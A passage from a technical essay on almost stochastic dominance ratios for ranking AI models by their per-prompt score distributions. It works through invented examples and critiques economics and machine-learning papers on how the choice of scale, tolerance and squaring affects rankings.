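Still, the test has to exclude some evaluators, because a rule that requires everyone to agree lets people with very odd tastes block a ranking. Suppose that Old and a third model take a test with 1,000 prompts. The third model scores 0.9 on all of them. Old scores 0.7 on 500 prompts, 0.9 on 499 and 0.91 on one. An evaluator who cares only about the difference between 0.9 and 0.91 prefers Old, so the third model doesn't dominate Old, though few people would want that evaluator to block the ranking.

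A very small tolerance removes this veto. The MVR of the third model over Old is about 0.0001, so the ranking holds even at a tolerance of 0.0007, where the test still covers the evaluator who worries about catastrophic answers. An evaluator can therefore exclude silly preferences with a tolerance far below 0.05.

A tolerance can also be too small. If New had one zero in 1,000 prompts, its MVR over Old would be about 0.007, so it would fail at a tolerance of 0.001, even though that zero might be a grading error. The test suite would need about 7,000 prompts for New to have a single zero and still pass. Few comparisons between models would produce a ranking under a rule that strict, and an evaluator who gets no ranking may well go back to comparing averages.

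The limit on slopes is also a blunt way to decide whom to exclude, because it applies equally to the person fixated on 0.91 and the person worried about weapons. If a score of 0 is much worse than the scale reflects, an evaluator can change the scale instead of the tolerance.

### Changing the score scale

Suppose that the evaluator decides that New's worst answers deserve −10 instead of 0, and leaves all the other scores alone. The answers are the same and so is their order from worst to best. The violating area is now

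0.01 × (0.7 + 10) = 0.107,

while the compensating area is still 0.098. New's MVR over Old rises from 0.067 to 0.107/0.205, or 0.52. Its average falls from 0.891 to 0.791, just below Old's 0.80, so the ranking flips: New no longer almost dominates Old at any tolerance below 0.5, and Old now almost dominates New. But Old does so only at tolerances of about 0.48 or higher, which cover people whose slopes differ by no more than about 9%. At any of the measured tolerances, neither model almost dominates the other.

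First-order dominance doesn't depend on the scale in this way. If each model's scores are sorted from worst to best and one model's score is at least as high as the other's at every position, that remains true under any relabeling that preserves the order of the scores. If New had scored 0.7 on its worst 1% of prompts, it would dominate Old whether the evaluator called that score 0.7, 0.1 or −10.

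Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) point out in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* that Leshno and Levy's ratio stays the same only under linear rescaling, which means multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant. For instance, turning scores into percentages doesn't change the ratio, because it makes both areas in the ratio 100 times as large.

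For New and Old, it is easy to see how much freedom the other rescalings allow. Let *a* be the distance from New's worst score to Old's lower score, and *b* the distance from there to the score that both models reach on their better prompts. Then

MVR = *a* / (*a* + 49*b*).

On the original scale, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2. An evaluator can produce any value between 0 and 1 by stretching one distance or the other. Someone who picks the scale after seeing the results can therefore get whichever ranking they like, so evaluators should fix both the scale and the tolerance in advance.

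The reason is that relabeling the scores changes the group of evaluators who have to agree. Whatever the tolerance, that group includes the person who values every point equally, and the tolerance limits how far everyone else in it can differ from that person. Choosing a scale means choosing who that person is. On the original scale, they think the fall from Old's lower score to New's worst is 3.5 times as bad as the fall from 0.9 to 0.7. On the scale that goes down to −10, they think it is 53.5 times as bad.

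### Scores from AI judges

Evaluators often have other language models grade the answers, as Abhishek and colleagues did in *SHARP*, and such a judge might score each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. Converting the original scores exactly, with 0 becoming 1 and 1 becoming 10, would leave New's MVR at 0.067. But this turns 0.7 into 7.3 and 0.9 into 9.1, which a judge restricted to whole numbers would score as 7 and 9. The violating area is then 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and the compensating area is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98, for an MVR of 0.058. Rounding alone moves New's MVR from just above 0.059, the tolerance measured in the lottery experiments, to just below it.

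Errors in the spacing of scores can matter more. A judge's step from 7 to 9 may not represent the same improvement as its step from 1 to 3. Suppose that human experts rank the answers in the same order as the judge, but would give an 8 to the answers that the judge scores at 7. Calibrating the judge by converting its scores to the experts' scores gives a violating area of 0.07 and a compensating area of 0.49. The MVR is then 0.125, more than twice its previous value, even though the ranking of the answers is unchanged.

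How developers should check a judge therefore depends on the claim they want to make. If the judge puts the answers in exactly the same order as experts do, that is enough to support a claim of first-order dominance. A claim about the MVR also requires the judge to get the distances between answers right, and a high rank correlation (a measure of how well two orderings match) is no evidence of that.

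If a judge has to give a 1 both to a useless reply and to working instructions for a weapon, calibration can't recover the difference, because both have the same score. A 1-to-10 scale also limits how bad the worst answer can look. An answer 49 times as far below a 7 as a 7 is below a 9 would need a score of −91. A scale with no lower limit raises separate difficulties for rare failures.

### Indices that ignore the scale

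Dominance is unchanged by any increasing rescaling of the scores. Del Barrio and colleagues consider it highly desirable for a measure of departure from dominance to have the same property, and they analyze three indices that do. Each index is the probability that the supposedly worse model outscores the better one, under a different way of pairing the two models' scores.

The simplest index is the share of positions at which the favored model is behind when both models' scores are sorted from worst to best. Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate it with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. The men are taller at every position except the third and fourth, so the index is 2/20, or 0.10. Francis Galton used the same count in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15 measurements. The order was reversed at only two positions, which Galton took as good evidence of a difference.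 Mathematicians later showed that two samples from the same distribution would have two or fewer reversals with a probability of 3/16.

A second index is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the supposedly worse model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the better one. This is easy to explain, but it doesn't really measure departure from dominance, because it can be well above zero when dominance holds exactly. For example, a model that scores 0.8 on half its prompts and 1 on the rest dominates Old, yet a random score from Old is higher than a random score from that model a quarter of the time.

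The third index uses the pairing most favorable to dominance. In the height example, swapping the third and fourth women leaves only one woman taller than the man she is paired with, so the index is 1/20, or 0.05. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that this index equals the largest amount by which the favored model's CDF exceeds the other's. It is also the smallest share of scores that an evaluator would have to discard, from the bottom of the favored distribution and the top of the other, for the rest to satisfy dominance exactly.

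Their main numerical example compares a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 to one with a standard deviation of 20 and a mean of either 116 or 105. The unequal spreads rule out exact dominance, but the wider distribution comes much closer to dominating when its mean is 116. The table adds the MVR and the two invented models.

| Measure | Mean 116 over mean 100 | Mean 105 over mean 100 | New over Old | New over Old, with zeros relabeled −10 |
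|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing by position | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random pairing | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Most favorable pairing | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MVR | 0.014 | 0.22 | 0.067 | 0.52 |

All three indices depend on how often New falls behind Old, not on how far. They are 0.01 for New over Old before and after the relabeling, and would still be 0.01 if the evaluator relabeled the zeros as minus a million. They would also be 0.01 if New scored 0.69 on its worst prompts instead of 0, a shortfall so small that the MVR would be about 0.001.

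As a result, these indices can't replace the MVR. A low index value doesn't guarantee that the favored model has the higher average, as the last column of the table shows, or identify a group of evaluators who would all prefer that model. This trade-off is unavoidable. Making the worst answers count for more is itself an increasing rescaling, so an index that stays the same under every increasing rescaling can't reflect how bad those answers are.

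For these two models, however, the scale-free numbers do give the earlier threshold of 49, above which the fall to New's worst score is bad enough for an evaluator to prefer Old. The index based on the most favorable pairing is 0.01 for New over Old and 0.49 for Old over New, and 0.49 / 0.01 = 49. Unlike the MVR, this threshold is the same on every scale.

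## The second-order version for risk-averse evaluators

The first-order MVR is based on a group of evaluators that includes some who like risk. At a tolerance of 0.10, someone in the group may value a point near the top of the scale nine times as much as a point near the bottom. Few people judge safety that way, and a safety evaluator is more likely to think that a drop in score does more harm than an equal rise does good. Such an evaluator may want a ranking based only on people who share that view.

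Suppose a model called Steady scores 0.8 on every prompt. It has the same average as Old but none of Old's 0.7s or 0.9s. Steady's CDF is 0.5 below Old's between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.5 above it between 0.8 and 0.9. The two areas are equal, so the MVR is 0.5 and neither model almost dominates the other. But Steady has exact second-order dominance over Old, so no risk-averse evaluator would prefer Old.

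New fails the exact second-order test because it falls behind at the bottom of the scale, where a shortfall matters most to risk-averse evaluators. An "almost" version of the test needs a way to measure that violation, and economists have proposed several.

### Leshno and Levy's definition

Write *F*₂(*x*) and *G*₂(*x*) for the running areas under the CDFs of models A and B, from the bottom of the scale up to *x*. Leshno and Levy count a violation only at scores where both *F* > *G* and *F*₂ > *G*₂. If *V*\* is the area between the two CDFs over those scores, A almost dominates B at tolerance *ε* when

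*V*\* ≤ *ε* (*V* + *C*) and mean of A ≥ mean of B.

The second-order rule divides by the same total area as the first-order rule, but it lets an early lead cancel a later shortfall. In Leshno and Levy's proposed experiment, the gamble with a top prize of 50 falls behind the other between payoffs of 15 and 20. Its earlier lead, from paying 9 instead of 5, cancels the shortfall up to 19, so only a fifth of the first-order violation counts and the ratio drops from 0.147 to 0.029.

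New has no earlier lead to draw on. Its whole violating area of 0.007 counts, and its ratio over Old is still 0.067.

The matching group of evaluators is different too. It depends on −*u*″(*x*), the speed at which marginal utility falls, or the curvature of the utility function. The first-order rule limits how much slopes can differ, while this rule limits how much curvature can differ:

−*u*″(*x*) ≤ (1/*ε* − 1) × inf(−*u*″) for every score *x*.

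At a tolerance of 0.10, marginal utility may fall up to nine times as fast at one score as at another. Leshno and Levy stated that A almost dominates B exactly when everyone in this group gets at least as much expected utility from A. They proved the first-order theorem in detail but only outlined a proof of this one, saying the arguments were the same.

The definition is awkward even apart from the theorem. It needs a separate condition on the averages because the condition on areas doesn't imply it. When the averages are equal, two distributions can each almost dominate the other, and Leshno and Levy advise using the ranking with the smaller ratio.

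### The counterexample

The theorem is false. In *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, Tzeng, Huang and Shih compare two gambles with payoffs between 0 and 5:

- A pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, for an average of 11/4.
- B pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4, for an average of 5/2.

A's CDF lies above B's only between 2 and 3, and A's running area overtakes B's at 2.5. Leshno and Levy's violation is therefore the area between the CDFs from 2.5 to 3, which is 1/4. The total area is 5/4, so the ratio is 1/5. According to the theorem, every evaluator whose utility function varies in curvature by a factor of at most 4 should like A at least as much as B.

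Tzeng and colleagues then construct someone who doesn't. This person's marginal utility starts at 10.5 and falls by 1 per unit up to a payoff of 2.5, by 4 per unit from there to 4, and by 1 per unit from 4 to 5. The curvature varies by exactly the permitted factor. With the utility of 0 set to zero, payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5 have utilities of 10, 19, 26.625 and 32.125:

- A: 3/4 × 19 + 1/4 × 32.125 = 22.28125
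- B: 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 26.625 = 22.46875

The evaluator prefers B by 3/16.

Leshno and Levy's definition doesn't capture this because it includes nothing above 3, where A's CDF drops below B's. A's running area stays larger than B's until 4, because the excess built up before 3 shrinks only gradually. The evaluator's marginal utility falls fastest between 2.5 and 4, the whole range where A's running area is larger.

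### The corrected definition

Tzeng and colleagues keep the same group of evaluators and change the areas. They measure the violation between the running areas instead of between the CDFs:

*V*₂ = ∫ max(*F*₂(*x*) − *G*₂(*x*), 0) d*x*

*C*₂ = ∫ max(*G*₂(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*), 0) d*x*

A almost dominates B at tolerance *ε* if *V*₂ ≤ *ε* (*V*₂ + *C*₂) and A's average is at least as high as B's. In the counterexample, *V*₂ is 3/16 and *C*₂ is 5/16, so the ratio *V*₂/(*V*₂ + *C*₂) is 3/8 instead of 1/5. At a tolerance of 3/8, the group includes only evaluators whose curvature varies by at most a factor of 5/3, which excludes the evaluator who prefers B.

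The proof reuses the first-order argument one level up. Integrating the earlier equation for expected utility by parts gives

E[*u*(A)] − E[*u*(B)] = *u*′(*b*) *D* + ∫ [−*u*″(*x*)] [*G*₂(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)] d*x*,

where *b* is the top of the scale and *D* is the difference in averages. The term *u*′(*b*)*D* can't be negative if A has at least as high an average. The integral looks just like the first-order equation, with curvature in place of slope and running areas in place of CDFs. If curvature ranges from *k* to *K*, the integral is at least *kC*₂ − *KV*₂, and the limits on the ratio and on curvature together keep that from being negative.

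Conversely, if the ratio is too large, some evaluator in the permitted class will prefer B. This evaluator has the highest permitted curvature wherever *F*₂ lies above *G*₂, the lowest elsewhere, and a marginal utility of zero at the top of the scale, so A's higher average adds nothing in the first term. If the condition on the averages fails instead, an evaluator whose marginal utility is high and nearly constant will prefer B.

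For New over Old on the scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the running areas grows to 0.007 at a score of 0.7 and closes at 0.714, which gives *V*₂ = 0.0025. From there New's running area is smaller, and *C*₂ = 0.01755. The corrected ratio is

0.0025 / 0.02005 ≈ 0.125,

almost twice the original 0.067. It permits curvature to vary by a factor of about 7.

### The lost hierarchy

Exact first-order dominance implies exact second-order dominance, but *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) shows that almost first-order dominance does not imply almost second-order dominance under the corrected definition. For example, at a tolerance of 0.10, New almost dominates Old under the first-order rule but not under the corrected second-order rule.

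The example in the note is more drastic. One gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other pays 1/3 for certain. The risky gamble has a first-order ratio of 1/3, but its corrected second-order ratio is 2/3, so it fails the second-order test at every tolerance below 0.5. For example, an evaluator with the utility function 2*x* − *x*² prefers the certain payoff, which gives an expected utility of 5/9 rather than 0.5. This function has the same curvature everywhere, so the evaluator belongs to the second-order group at every tolerance. But no first-order group includes them, because their marginal utility is zero at a payoff of 1.

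Leshno and Levy's original definition does preserve the hierarchy. It counts only part of the first-order violation and divides by the same total, so its ratio can never be larger than the MVR. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original might be the better choice for anyone who values the hierarchy. That seems a poor choice, because we measure areas to find out which evaluators would agree with the ranking, and the original second-order ratio identifies them incorrectly.

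The broken hierarchy is also a smaller problem than it looks. A tolerance of 0.10 limits slopes under the first-order rule and curvature under the second-order rule, so it excludes different people in each case. Tzeng and colleagues remark that the two tolerances needn't be equal. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a tolerance measured for the first-order rule in the corrected second-order one.

### Where the scale ends

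The corrected ratio has another problem, which matters more for test scores. Neither New nor Old ever scores above 0.9, so their CDFs are identical from there on, but their running areas still differ. New's is smaller by 0.091, its lead in average score, at 0.9 and at every point above it. Each extra stretch of unused scale therefore adds to *C*₂ and makes New look better.

| Declared top of the scale | *V*₂ | *C*₂ | Corrected ratio, New over Old |
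|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.0085 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0176 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.837 | 0.003 |

Each answer's score is the same in every row, and the first-order MVR is always 0.067. Moving the bottom of the scale below 0 changes neither ratio.

Stretching the declared scale removes the most cautious evaluators from the group, without anyone having to mention it. The limit on curvature applies to the whole scale, including scores that neither model ever gets, so every evaluator's marginal utility has to keep falling until the top of the scale. If the scale runs to 10, marginal utility must still be well above zero at 0.9. At a tolerance of 0.05, an evaluator on a scale from 0 to 1 may value a small gain at 0 up to 172 times as much as the same gain at 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 10, the limit is about 2.9 times.

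Fixing a small tolerance in advance doesn't prevent this. *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost* (Guo, Wong and Zhu, 2013) recommends a value much smaller than one half, such as 5%, for both the corrected rule and the first-order one. New fails at 5% on the scale from 0 to 1. It would pass if the evaluator added bonus marks that raised the maximum to 1.33, even if neither model earned any. Anyone using the corrected ratio therefore also has to fix the top of the scale in advance.

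Some scores, such as the number of security flaws an agent finds in a day, have no maximum. Baíllo and colleagues point out that the corrected ratio is then undefined unless the averages are equal. When they differ, the gap between the running areas approaches the difference in averages instead of zero, so the total area is infinite. Raising the top of the scale indefinitely doesn't help, because New's ratio shrinks toward zero and New would eventually pass at any tolerance.

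Baíllo and colleagues list three ways around the problem. An evaluator can assume that scores lie in a fixed range, which brings back the question of where the range ends. They can compare only distributions with equal averages and finite variances, in which case *C*₂ − *V*₂ is half the difference between the variances, but two models rarely have the same average. Or they can trim the tails of the distributions. Trimming the worst 1% of New's scores would delete every one of its failures. (A machine-learning version of the second-order ratio integrates quantiles, which run over shares of prompts from 0 to 1, so it has no such endpoint to choose.)

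### Limiting both slope and curvature

Tsetlin, Winkler and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Almost Stochastic Dominance*, observed that almost dominance "has not caught on in practice" and proposed a version with two tolerances. One limits how much the slope of an evaluator's utility function can vary, and the other limits how much its curvature can vary. Only evaluators within both limits count. They always belong to the first-order group with the same slope tolerance, which restores the hierarchy, and they all still agree with the ranking.

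The simplest case puts no limit on curvature and covers every risk-averse evaluator whose slopes differ by no more than the permitted factor. Let *L* be the largest amount by which A's running area exceeds B's. The evaluator most hostile to A has the steepest permitted slope up to the score where that happens and the shallowest slope beyond it. Up to that score A loses *L*, and beyond it A gains *D* + *L*. A therefore passes if its average is at least as high as B's and

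*L* / (*D* + 2*L*) ≤ *ε*.

For New over Old, *L* is 0.007 and *D* is 0.091, so the ratio is 0.007/0.105, or 0.067. This ratio equals the first-order MVR because the evaluator on the boundary of the first-order group is already risk-averse. Excluding evaluators who like risk therefore doesn't change the result for New, but it does change the result for Steady. The ratio doesn't depend on where the scale ends.

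| Comparison | First-order MVR | Original second-order ratio | Corrected ratio | Slope limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady over Old | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New over Old, scale 0 to 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| A over B in the 2013 counterexample | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Even chance of 0 or 1, over a certain 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Chang, Liu and Hung (2018), in *Revisiting generalized almost stochastic dominance*, object that the rule starts from utility functions, which nobody observes, instead of from areas between distributions, and that evaluators can apply it only numerically. The test does require a search over every possible part of the scale when curvature is limited, but it takes a single division otherwise. The second objection therefore has little force for an evaluator who is content to limit only slopes.

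Chang and colleagues offer a definition that drops the limit on curvature and uses Leshno and Levy's *V*\* in place of *L*. The two definitions agree on all four comparisons in the table, but they can differ when A's running area overtakes B's in two separate places, because *V*\* is the sum of the two violations and *L* is only the larger one. Chang and colleagues claim that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, but the dissenter in their proof isn't risk-averse, because the dissenter's slope rises where the violation begins and a risk-averse person's slope never rises. A pass on their test is therefore safe to rely on, but every evaluator in the group might still prefer a model that fails.

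### Limiting risk aversion directly

A limit on curvature is also an odd way to decide whose preferences are extreme. Luo, Chen and Jaillet (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Almost Second-degree Stochastic Dominance*, relay the criticism that the corrected rule admits every quadratic utility function, including those whose marginal utility drops to zero at the top of the scale, but can exclude the logarithm, a standard choice in economics. Between scores of 0.1 and 1, the logarithm's slope varies by a factor of only 10, but its curvature varies by a factor of 100, so only a tolerance below 0.01 would include it.

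Luo and colleagues nevertheless used the corrected rule to build investment portfolios from 49 industries. Their portfolios generally earned more on held-out data than those chosen by exact second-order dominance or the mean-variance rule, but also carried more risk. A ranking that tolerates violations can therefore favor the riskier option, even when it is designed for risk-averse evaluators.

Luo and Tan (2020), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers*, instead cap risk aversion, measured by −*u*″(*x*)/*u*′(*x*). The cap gives a simple formula, and an evaluator can sometimes establish the ranking from averages and variances alone, which would help when a developer publishes only those.

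If risk aversion is capped anywhere below about 4.9 across the scale, every evaluator within the cap prefers New to Old. At a constant risk aversion of 4.9, marginal utility halves with each 0.14-point increase in score.

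## The squared violation ratio used in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took almost dominance largely from a group of statisticians, whose measure of the violation, unlike Leshno and Levy's, squares each gap between the two models' quantiles before adding the gaps up. For New over Old, the squared violation ratio is 0.20, three times the MVR of 0.067.

### Squaring the gaps

Write *Q*_A(*p*) and *Q*_B(*p*) for the quantile functions of models A and B, so that *p* runs from 0 at a model's worst prompt to 1 at its best. The squared violation ratio of A over B is

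∫ max(*Q*_B(*p*) − *Q*_A(*p*), 0)² d*p* / ∫ (*Q*_A(*p*) − *Q*_B(*p*))² d*p*.

The numerator covers only the positions where A is behind, and the denominator covers every position. The ratio is 0 if A has exact first-order dominance and 1 if B does. Swapping the models changes the ratio to 1 minus its original value, as with the MVR.

New is 0.7 behind Old on its worst 1% of prompts and 0.2 ahead on the next 49%:

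- Losses: 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049
- Gains: 0.49 × 0.2² = 0.0196

The ratio is 0.0049/0.0245, or 0.20. Squaring reduces New's gains from 14 times its losses to 4 times, because each loss is 3.5 times as big as each gain. The squared ratio is higher than the MVR for a model with a few deep losses and lower for one with many shallow losses. A safety evaluator might welcome the extra weight on deep losses.

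Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) introduced the ratio in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, with comparisons between treatments or production methods in mind. They asked how far two distributions would have to move before one dominated the other, measuring the movement with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the average squared gap between quantiles. The smallest such move takes both distributions to their midpoint wherever they are in the wrong order. For New and Old, it raises New's worst 1% from 0 to 0.35 and lowers Old's worst 1% from 0.7 to 0.35. The squared length of that move is 0.00245, exactly half of New's squared losses. Dropping the factor of one half and dividing by the squared distance between the original distributions gives the ratio.

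This derivation does not use utility functions. Del Barrio and colleagues mention Leshno and Levy's ratio as a related index with "a very different motivation". Their own ratio also had a practical advantage, since they could work out how its estimates vary in large samples, and no such theory was available for the older ratio.

### From training runs to a software package

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) brought the squared ratio into natural language processing in *Deep Dominance*. Their problem was that training the same neural network twice gives different results, because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. Researchers also choose many settings, such as the number of neurons in a layer, more or less arbitrarily. Comparing one run of each method may therefore show only which run was luckier.

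One example compares two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, on labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Over thousands of runs, Adam had the higher average accuracy (0.9224 against 0.9190) and the higher minimum, but RMSprop had the higher median and maximum, so averages and medians alone aren't enough to decide which to use.

Dror and colleagues wanted a method that tests for statistical significance under realistic assumptions, reaches a decision in most cases and reports how much confidence the decision deserves. They tried three methods on 510 existing comparisons between networks that label sequences of words. The first, which required the winner to have a higher average and a smaller standard deviation, picked a winner in 49% of cases. The second, a test for exact stochastic order, picked one in just under 1%. The third, Almost Stochastic Order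 (ASO), is the significance test built on the squared ratio, and it picked a winner every time.

The 100% is weak evidence for the test, because comparing averages would also name a winner nearly every time. Dror and colleagues declared a winner whenever the test put the ratio below 0.5, so one method only had to account for more than half of the squared gaps. They also state that the test must choose one method unless the ratio is exactly 0.5 in both directions, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The two true ratios add up to 1, but the test uses an upper confidence bound for each, and these bounds add up to more than 1. Both can exceed 0.5 when the scores are few or noisy.

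They also describe the ratio as reflecting the probability mass on which the other method is ahead. This is a misreading, because the ratio also depends on the size of the gaps. Old is ahead of New on only 1% of the probability mass, but the ratio is 0.20.

More important for safety, each score in these experiments was one training run's result on a whole test set. The distribution therefore showed how a training method varies from run to run, not how one trained model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. If New were one such run, its only score in the comparison would be its average, 0.891, which would hide its zeros.

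Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *Deep-Significance*, released a free software package that includes the test, several older significance tests and a correction for comparing many methods at once. They recommend ASO when the scores have an unusual or unknown distribution, and suggest requiring the upper bound on the ratio to fall below 0.2 instead of 0.5. Their worked example again uses training runs, this time of a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. An evaluator can instead enter one score per prompt, as later work on language models did.

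Dror and colleagues use "almost stochastic order" and "almost stochastic dominance" interchangeably, and credit del Barrio and colleagues with defining the concept. The shared names hide a change in the ratio, so a reader who knows Leshno and Levy's theorem could easily assume that the theorem covers the number the software prints.

### A lower average can win

It doesn't. Under Leshno and Levy's rule, the favored model always has the higher average. Squaring the gaps breaks this link.

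Suppose one model, Even, scores 0.1 on every prompt, while another, Patchy, scores 0 on 90% of prompts and 0.99 on the other 10%. Patchy's average is 0.099, slightly below Even's. Its squared losses are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, and its squared gains are 0.1 × 0.89² = 0.079. The squared ratio of Patchy over Even is therefore 0.10, which meets a threshold of 0.2. The MVR is 0.503, so Patchy doesn't almost dominate Even at any tolerance below 0.5.

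A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. If Even scored 0.01 on every prompt and Patchy scored 0.98 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, Patchy would still have the lower average, but the ratio would be about 0.01. Squaring gives large gains so much weight that a few of them can outweigh small losses almost everywhere else. This leniency could matter for a new model that does very well on a handful of hard tasks and slightly worse on all the others.

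The problem doesn't arise with normal distributions, which Del Barrio and colleagues use to illustrate their ratio. For these, the ratio is below one half exactly when the favored distribution has the higher mean. Benchmark scores are often lopsided, with most answers near one end of the scale, so this guarantee doesn't extend to them.

### Rankings that go in circles

The squared ratio can also produce a circle. Each of the models below gets three different scores, on a third of the prompts each.

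| Model | Worst third | Middle third | Best third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.453 |
| Y | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.467 |
| Z | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.480 |

The squared ratio of X over Y is 0.47, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so X beats Y. The ratio of Y over Z is also 0.47, so Y beats Z. But the ratio of X over Z is 0.89, so Z beats X with a ratio of 0.11. An evaluator who picks the winner of each pair would replace Z with Y, Y with X, and X with Z again. The MVR ranks the same models in the order of their averages, with Z first and X last.

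Even when comparisons don't form a cycle, model A can pass against B and B against C while A fails against C. Müller and Wiesel give an example at a threshold of 0.10, which can be read as two successive updates to a model. Each update lowers the worst 1% of scores by one point and raises a different 10% of scores by one point. The ratio for each update is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 1/11, so each passes. Across both updates, the worst scores fall by two points, which counts as four after squaring, while the gains are at separate positions and still count as one each. The ratio of the final model over the original is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or 1/6, which fails.

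After nine such updates, the squared ratio for the latest release against the original would be 0.47, even though every release passed easily against the one before. The MVR would be 1/11 both at every step and from first to last. The rising squared ratio reflects a real drop of nine points in the worst scores, but a developer who tests each release only against its predecessor won't notice it.

These failures also show that the squared ratio doesn't match the unanimous preferences of any group of evaluators, because such preferences are always transitive. The example with two updates can be adapted to break transitivity at any threshold between 0 and 1. New's MVR of 0.067 means that everyone whose marginal utility varies by a factor of at most 14 agrees with the ranking. Its squared ratio of 0.20 can't be interpreted this way, and the tolerances estimated from lotteries and insurance policies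 don't apply to it.

Müller and Wiesel conclude that squared ratios can be useful for measuring distance from dominance but don't by themselves give an ordering suitable for decisions. That seems right. A squared ratio reported beside the averages adds information about how deep the losses are, but it can't replace the averages.

### A second-order ratio that nearly erases New's failures

Nitsure and colleagues carried the squared ratio over to second-order dominance and used it to compare language models. They argued that first-order comparisons don't properly assess the low end of a score distribution. Their ratio uses integrated quantiles:

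*I*(*p*) = ∫₀ᵖ *Q*(*t*) d*t*.

The second-order ratio compares the two models' running totals, each adding up a model's scores from its worst prompt upward. One model has exact second-order dominance over another if its running total is at least as high at every point. The ratio squares the gaps between the two totals, then divides the sum of the squared gaps where the favored model's total is lower by the sum of all the squared gaps.

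For New and Old, the running totals differ as follows:

- New falls behind by up to 0.007 over the worst 1% of prompts.
- It catches up at 4.5%.
- Its lead then grows to 0.091 at the halfway point and stays there.

The squared gaps against New add up to 0.0000007 and those in its favor to 0.0054, so the ratio is about 0.00014. By this measure, which is meant to be more sensitive to risk, New is very close to exact dominance over Old.

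The table shows how the different ratios for New over Old change if New fails on 5% of prompts instead of 1%.

| Ratio, New over Old | New scores 0 on 1% of prompts | New scores 0 on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MVR | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| Squared violation ratio | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Corrected second-order ratio, scale 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.61 |
| Squared second-order ratio | 0.00014 | 0.049 |

With failures on one prompt in 20, the squared first-order ratio and the corrected second-order ratio from economics both favor Old. The ratio from Nitsure and colleagues still favors New and would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

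The two ratios differ partly because they integrate over different things. The corrected ratio compares areas along the scale of scores, where New is behind from 0 to 0.714, or most of the way, whereas the squared ratio runs along the prompts ordered from worst to best, where New is behind for only 4.5% of the distance. This change alone, without squaring, reduces the ratio from 0.125 to 0.0024. Squaring shrinks it further because New's largest deficit is 1/13 of its largest lead, which becomes 1/169 when squared. The lead also counts again at every position in the upper half, even though the two models' scores are identical there.

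As a result, the violation grows with the cube of the failure rate. Halving the rate cuts the violation to an eighth, and failing on one prompt in a thousand has almost no effect.

Using averages instead of totals would avoid much of this. Nitsure and colleagues explain second-order dominance through the tail value at risk, which is the average score on a model's worst 1% of prompts, worst 2%, and so on. New's average on its worst 1% is 0.7 lower than Old's, but the gap between their running totals at that point is only 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The choice doesn't affect exact dominance, because dividing both totals by the same share of prompts can't change which is larger. But squaring the gaps between tail averages would give New a ratio of about 0.27, roughly 2,000 times the ratio based on totals.

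The ratio can still reflect severity if the score scale does. Relabeling New's zeros as −10 makes Old's running total higher at every position, which raises the ratio from 0.00014 to 1.

Nitsure and colleagues prove a link between their ratio and one kind of risk-averse preference, which ranks models by their average score minus a penalty called the Gini tail. The difference equals the expected score on the worse of two randomly chosen prompts. If the ratio is small, the favored model can't be much worse by this measure. For New and Old, the theorem guarantees that New falls short by no more than 0.0017, and New is in fact well ahead, with 0.882 to Old's 0.75. But the measure is only mildly cautious, because two randomly chosen answers will rarely include a failure that happens once in a hundred.

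### Ranking many models without a threshold

Nitsure and colleagues also wanted to rank a dozen models at once, but found it hard to choose one threshold that gave consistent results across all pairs. Their alternative, relative stochastic dominance, needs no threshold. They average each model's violation ratios against all the other models, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. They then test each pair of models for a significant difference between their averages and order the models by number of wins.

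Ranking models by a single number can't produce a cycle. For X, Y and Z, the averages of the first-order squared ratios are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.32, which puts Z first and X last. But the order of two models depends on which others are in the group. With only X and Y, X ranks above Y, 0.47 to 0.53. Adding Z reverses them. A developer could therefore improve a new model's position relative to an old one by choosing which other models to include.

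A relative ranking also doesn't show how large any violation is. The top model may almost fully dominate the others, or it may have large violations that are only smaller than theirs. With two models, relative dominance only tests whether the violation ratio is below 0.5, the same lenient rule that Dror and colleagues used.

### Metric portfolios

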